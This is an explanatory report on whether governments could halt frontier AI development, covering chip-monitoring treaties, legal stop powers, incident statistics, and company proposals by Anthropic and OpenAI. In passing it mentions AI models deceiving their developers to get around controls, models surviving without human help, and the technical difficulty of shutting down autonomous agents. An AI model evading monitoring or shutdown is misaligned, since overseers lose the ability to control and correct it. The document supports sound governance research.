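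Governments that do not want to restrain AI today might change their minds, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether they would still be able to restrain it. The paper lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and grades how easily governments could undo each one. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also worked on the plans for a chip moratorium.

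| How easily governments could undo it | Development |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers learn to deceive chip monitors; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips spread too widely to track; more countries learn to make them; developers can train one model across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; more countries become important in AI or less aligned with the US and China |
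| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a new method needs far less compute; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |

Barnett counts models that could help build a more harmful successor as "catastrophically dangerous". A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a frontier model, but anyone with its weights can run it on a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's drive, and no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before such a model exists.

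The compute needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve, by 3 to 60 times a year in the estimates Barnett cites. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, the time for a hundredfold fall is

log 100 ÷ log g.

If the number of chips needed for a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in 4.2 years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, this would take 1.1 years. An ordinary building could hold 1,000 chips. Getting down to 16 chips would take about eight years at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one.

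These dates assume that progress continues at the same rate after governments act. Progress might slow, because researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips and a ban would cover some of those experiments. The estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Even at the slow end, a rule based on compute alone would become outdated within a few years.

Across the same range, a complete stop in chip production would seriously slow AI development but not halt it. If the world's compute grows by 3.3 times a year and algorithms improve by 3 times, the combined gain is about 10 times a year. If every chip supplier stopped, only the gain from algorithms would remain, and a year's combined progress would take about 25 months. If algorithms improve by 60 times a year, it would take about 15.5 months.

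Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor their use, keep chipmaking in a few places, make developers report dangerous capabilities, and talk to rivals. He points out that governments would need much the same monitoring whether they wanted to halt, slow or steer AI.

Barnett's reasoning supports cheap measures better than expensive ones. If the threshold is unknown, a government can always say it may be close, which would justify almost any restriction at any time. A register of large chip purchases costs little if the danger turns out to be small. Keeping chipmaking concentrated is already costly, because Japan is spending trillions of yen on Rapidus to become less dependent on TSMC. Barnett's advice partly allows for projects like Rapidus, since he would let chipmaking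 equipment go to countries likely to comply with a future agreement.

### A draft treaty and how to check it

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have written a complete draft treaty for a halt. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, bring in their allies and press everyone else to join. The draft has two training thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations:

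- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would need no permission.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, so the limit leaves a wide margin at first. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 200 days.

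The draft treaty addresses this by restricting research too. States would forbid work on more capable general AI and work that makes the treaty harder to verify, but would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative. Progress also includes sudden jumps that average rates don't show. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

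The treaty's compute limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that amount, and each team in South Korea's model contest has about 1,000 processors for half a year, enough for at least six times the limit. The treaty would therefore end most national model programmes as well as the development of frontier models, although people could keep using existing models.

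States would need evidence that their rivals were complying with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might get it.

1. They find the chips. Inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Sales records, electricity use and intelligence work help to find undeclared ones. Later chips could prove their own location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world.
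2. They set aside sites that are too small to matter, after checking that these really are small.
3. They check what the remaining chips are doing. A data centre keeps a log of its work, and inspectors repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match.
4. They add up the time they cannot account for. If it is too short for a banned training run, the site passes.

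One of the more promising methods limits how much data can enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still serve customers, because a written answer takes only a few kilobytes. But it would be very slow to train a large model across several groups, since each full exchange of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights can involve terabytes. The method could probably work with small changes to existing equipment. However, AI companies are publishing ways to train with much less communication, and each improvement makes the limit less useful.

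Most of the other technical methods still need years of development. Inspectors can partly compensate, but only if states admit them to sites they would rather keep closed, including military data centres. Whistleblowers and interviews with researchers need no new technology and could reveal what the cameras miss. Barnett suggests that if trust broke down completely, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power, but they would lose the AI services they already use.

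*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines such checks with export controls and limits built into chips. Most of its mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart, so it is not independent evidence that the mechanisms would work.

The draft treaty describes fairly convincingly what a halt would require and shows how many parties would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections, and new powers that governments could abuse. They think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more than the treaty would, perhaps among ten people or fewer. That comparison will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

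### The argument that somebody else will build it

The best argument against stopping alone applies even to a careful developer that believes advanced AI could be disastrous. If that developer stops, its rivals continue, hire some of its staff and rent its chips. The dangerous system still arrives a few months later, built by people who worry less about safety. The careful developer also loses its influence over rules and standards, and it may never regain its position. It should therefore keep going until everyone agrees to stop. Governments can reason about each other in the same way. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him.

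Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the careful developer builds the system first and 15 per cent if a rival does. By stopping, the careful developer raises the risk by half but gives everyone six more months. That delay would have to cut the rival's risk by a third to bring it back to 10 per cent. If the two developers are equally dangerous, stopping adds no risk and any useful delay is a gain. Scher and colleagues are close to this view, because they think nobody knows how to align such a system. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much safer the careful developer is, and that developer has an obvious interest in believing it is a lot safer.

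People often misjudge races, but that does not show that stopping alone is safe. Americans feared Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose machines found no market. Today, China looks like a distant rival if judged by its compute and a close one if judged by its models. The United States could also underestimate China, particularly if China had a secret project. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist but might be built later. The possibility of error is a good reason to collect better information and allow inspections.

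Another reply is that even a short delay is valuable. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, for example, gave it time to fix security weaknesses. Six months might be enough to start a register of chips or test a monitoring method, but it would probably not be enough to solve alignment if Scher and colleagues are right that even five years might be too short. Algorithms would also improve during those six months, by about 1.7 times at the slow rate and nearly 8 times at the fast one. Developers who resumed training could therefore advance quickly and use up some of the time gained. A short delay is most useful when there is a specific task to finish before it ends.

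People who favour restraint also point out that states have limited other dangerous technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, which Barnett cites as a precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite the treaties on chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. These treaties show that rivals can agree to limits. AI chips resemble nuclear materials in some ways, since few factories make them and inspectors can count them.

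The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker in other respects. Companies sell AI to millions of customers, and AI models can be copied onto a hard drive, neither of which is true of nuclear warheads. Inspectors under START counted weapons that both sides already had, whereas a halt to AI development would have to prevent both sides from building something new and extremely profitable. States also agreed on the nuclear limits together. When countries restricted embryonic stem-cell research separately, each reduced the research within its own borders, and scientists elsewhere carried on.

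## Who has the authority to decide on a halt

No law in Japan, Korea, the European Union or the United States clearly allows an official to order every developer to stop training AI models. Officials can block some sales and exports, and in some places they can shut down a running service. A halt to development would have to take effect before there is a product to block.

### What American officials can already do

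In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it never published its evidence. These controls can cover foreign nationals inside the United States, so an order could also disrupt training at a company with many foreign researchers, but it could not easily stop American staff from training a model domestically.

A company has few ways to get such an order reviewed. The main export-control statute exempts the department from most of the court review that other agencies face, so a company would probably have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #173* that Anthropic instead sent people to Washington to negotiate.

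The president's emergency economic powers apply to threats from abroad and to dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so they suit a ban on exporting models better than a ban on making them. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under a different law, the Defense Production Act, but it only required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

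Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, plans a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Perez points out that the relevant section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create a licence, and a president could replace the order in a day. The order also did not prevent the Anthropic directive a week later.

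The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can order a developer to destroy a model if the developer broke the law in making it. In 2021 it ordered a photo company, Everalbum, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The agency had to rely on the company's sworn statement, because outsiders can't easily confirm that no copy is left. This power doesn't cover a dangerous model that a company trained lawfully.

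Courts also need a legal wrong to act on. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop AI development, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. An American court would normally require the plaintiffs to prove that they themselves face imminent harm, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen.

US states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law lets state officials shut a model down. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the finished model and every version they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

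### The powers in Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

The European Commission has had the most direct power over frontier models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can make a company limit access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, as Perez explains. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. At Alphabet's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent of a year's turnover would be about $15 billion.

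The Commission can demand documents and test the model before acting, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission of a danger. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

This power covers a model's availability on the European market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into service, as well as models made solely for scientific research. The exemption protects university projects like CoSy's robots, but a frontier company can benefit from it too. If a company trained a very dangerous model in Europe and kept it for its own research, the Commission would have no clear way to order the company to stop. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company judges the risks of its own models.

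National authorities in the EU can order a company to withdraw other AI systems that break the rules. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, manufacturers will also have to build a stop button or something similar into these systems. The business operating the system will be responsible for using it, and the AI Act doesn't let any public authority do so.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister investigate a suspected breach of safety duties and order the company to end it. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is ₩30 million (about $20,000), a small sum for a company like SK Telecom. The minister's department also funds the sovereign model contest and plans to fund the frontier programme, so he would sometimes have to act against a project he was funding.

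A 2020 provision in Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" comes closer to giving someone the authority to order a halt. The head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because dozens of officials share the power and no organisation exists to use it.

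Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to encourage research. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but the Act gives it no power to fine them or order a halt. The government still has the most influence over Japanese developers through funding, since it can leave a company out of the next round of computing subsidies.

| | Stop training | Stop a release | Stop use | Evidence needed | Review |
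|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general power | Export controls, where foreigners would get access | Export controls; courts and the FTC after a legal violation | Unpublished in June 2026; otherwise proof of a violation | Very limited for export controls |
| European Union | No clear power | Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities, for other systems | Withdrawal or recall; suspension by the business using the system | Breach of duties or a serious risk | EU and national courts |
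| South Korea | No clear power | Science minister, if it breaches safety duties | Any central agency, by emergency shutdown | Finding of a breach, or imminent harm to people | Administrative courts |
| Japan | None in the AI Promotion Act | None in the AI Promotion Act | None in the AI Promotion Act | – | – |

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, took the cases for his study of AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified the cases independently. Perez left out 187 cases in which AI was only incidental, and the table covers the remaining 1,213.

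| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| The company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency's order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

People and institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch, and in 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

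In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but by Perez's count legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For systems that act over many steps with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases, so a new law alone would have done little about them.

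These figures are less exact than they look. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He also applied a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, which accounts for a good part of the 506. The 80 per cent of cases without a stop include some in which the product was withdrawn after the harm was complete, because such withdrawals did not count as stops.

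The database records harm from systems in use or on trial. It contains almost nothing about training runs that somebody should have stopped, which is the bigger limitation for anyone interested in a halt.

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI output, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. None of the seven fully specifies how officials should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when a system may restart. He left out general laws not written for AI, such as the one behind the June directive to Anthropic, so the count understates what a determined government could do.

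Even a clear legal order might not stop every part of an AI agent. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model provider cuts off access to the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still be carried out. Shutting down the agent's program leaves the model available to everyone else.

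### Two bills in Congress and the November elections

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the Cabinet according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Standard sets out the main terms:

- The bill bans AI that surpasses people in most intellectual fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It also restricts systems that could help to create such AI.
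- Until the new department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune an "advanced" system, or deploy one that is still unreleased.
- "Advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The department's head would adjust the number every year.
- People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the industry.

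If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days, while 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. The threshold would therefore apply to every current frontier developer but not to most universities. It is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The EU also uses 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk.

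One weakness of the pause is that its length depends on how quickly a president and Congress staff a new department. An administration that disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly, and opponents of AI in the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone. The computing threshold is much easier to enforce than the definition of superintelligence, which is hard to apply in advance because experts disagree about which systems could disempower humanity.

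Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act in July. It addresses dangerous use much better than dangerous training. Large developers would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after the kind of incident the bill defines. Developers would have to preserve the model's weights, so a company could later restart the same system.

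Neither bill has passed. Both will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The next Congress would be more receptive, because the Democrats won control in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari has already called for a pause and a ban on its first day. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

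Tests and audits seem more likely to become law than a ban, because some of the companies want them. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It has also endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The quickest route to legislation may be this year's defence bill, to which lawmakers are trying to add tighter chip controls, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. The chip controls would restrict foreign developers rather than American ones.

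### What Amodei wants the government to decide

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted compulsory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-level access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an international effort that would include authoritarian governments. Sam Altman promised to admit such evaluators to OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

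The September plan relied heavily on companies. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation and called for officials to have the power to stop a company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of his five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
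2. A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, officials can block its release, training or internal use under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Safety requirements rise with a model's abilities, and officials can stop training or deployment if a company doesn't meet them.

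He would let the states adopt stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the rules could still be liable for damage caused by carelessness.

The waiting period is his answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop a new model with the help of the last one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, or by less if staff used an older model during the wait. If automation cut development to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle three to four times as long. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is advancing fastest. However fast development became, a company could complete at most about six cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

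However, the rule does not limit how much better each model can be than the last, and critics concentrate on this gap. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Official approval might then make things worse. This is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on such judgements, but the waiting period does not depend on them.

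Others doubt Amodei's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since said he will make the stronger rules one of his top priorities, and the new Congress will give him an early chance to push for them.

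### OpenAI's limit and how it would measure intelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and to raise that limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

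To compare models, the company suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave the N pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gave three pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity.

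People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is harder to dispute than a panel's opinion, but it would make a poor legal threshold by itself. Developers would have to use the same text, divided into pieces of the same size, and the text would have to be secret because a model that has already seen it will score too well. Later training that teaches a model to hack or to run experiments may also barely change its perplexity, or even worsen it.

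OpenAI's proposal is vaguer than Amodei's about who would enforce the limit. OpenAI asks other leading developers to make the same commitment, partly because its September pause let competitors gain ground. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, does not think companies can manage the risks alone and wants them to work with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

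### Boards, the White House accord and talks with China

Until a law exists, company directors have the clearest legal right to stop a training run. Directors at OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection from investors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members own no shares, to choose a majority of its board. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so they could soon replace a board that defied them.

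The best test of a board's real power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors were gone. That dispute was not about a halt, but a board that wanted to stop the company's main work would face opposition from the same staff, many of whom own shares, and probably from the investors.

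The companies have written policies on when to stop, but they interpret the policies themselves. OpenAI says in its policy that it will halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it restricted some of the work and continued the rest. In its own policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two of three scenarios, depending on what competitors are doing.

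On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no provision for a halt. It may help in practice by giving directors a source of bad news other than the chief executive.

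No American body can stop a Chinese developer, so diplomats would have to arrange a joint halt. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bae told the Korean parliament that the two countries were discussing superintelligence by October 2026. Such talks give nobody the authority to stop a company. Amodei wants coordination with China but also supports tighter controls on the chips it can buy. These controls may give American negotiators something to trade, but they also give China a reason to suspect that a pause is meant to keep it behind.

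### Who should decide

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that people around the world should decide the limits on AI democratically, and admitted that the company did not know how to arrange this. It also suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. A similar body for AI could collect evidence that everyone trusted, but it could not force China or the United States, the two countries that matter most, to stop.

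Elected governments have the better claim to order a halt. They can compel a company to obey, and the voters who can replace them would bear both the danger and the lost benefits. Their record so far is not very reassuring, because the June directive showed how officials can use a broad power in secret. Anthropic replied that it would accept such a power only under a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could shut it down. Published reasons, a time limit and quick court review would meet much of this objection. Even with these safeguards, an American government would be deciding for billions of people who cannot vote in its elections.

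Experts might judge the evidence better than politicians. Aviation regulators ground aircraft without asking a parliament, and the public mostly accepts it. But those regulators have crashes to show them what counts as failure, while AI experts disagree about whether the central danger exists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. If they are right, policies designed to contain a superintelligence would do serious harm, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands. They prefer to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. Bengio and Hinton, who are at least as eminent, want a ban on superintelligence. An expert agency could apply a standard that a parliament had set, but if it had to choose the standard itself, the choice would depend largely on which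 experts the government appointed.

Companies usually see the evidence first and can act within hours, but they also have the most to lose from stopping, and their competitors may carry on. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it sets a good example on safety. It makes sense to require companies to stop in an emergency, when nobody else could act in time, but it is much harder to defend letting them decide when to restart, as OpenAI did for itself in October.

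Polls show wide support for limits and little trust in the companies. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a YouGov poll that year, 60 per cent of Britons supported banning AI smarter than people, and 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Campaign groups that want a ban paid for both surveys, and people may answer differently if a question mentions that a ban could mean losing medical treatments or letting China take the lead.

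In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier AI, were thus trusted less than the EU to regulate it. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, so a Korean government that ordered a halt would have much less public concern behind it than an American one.
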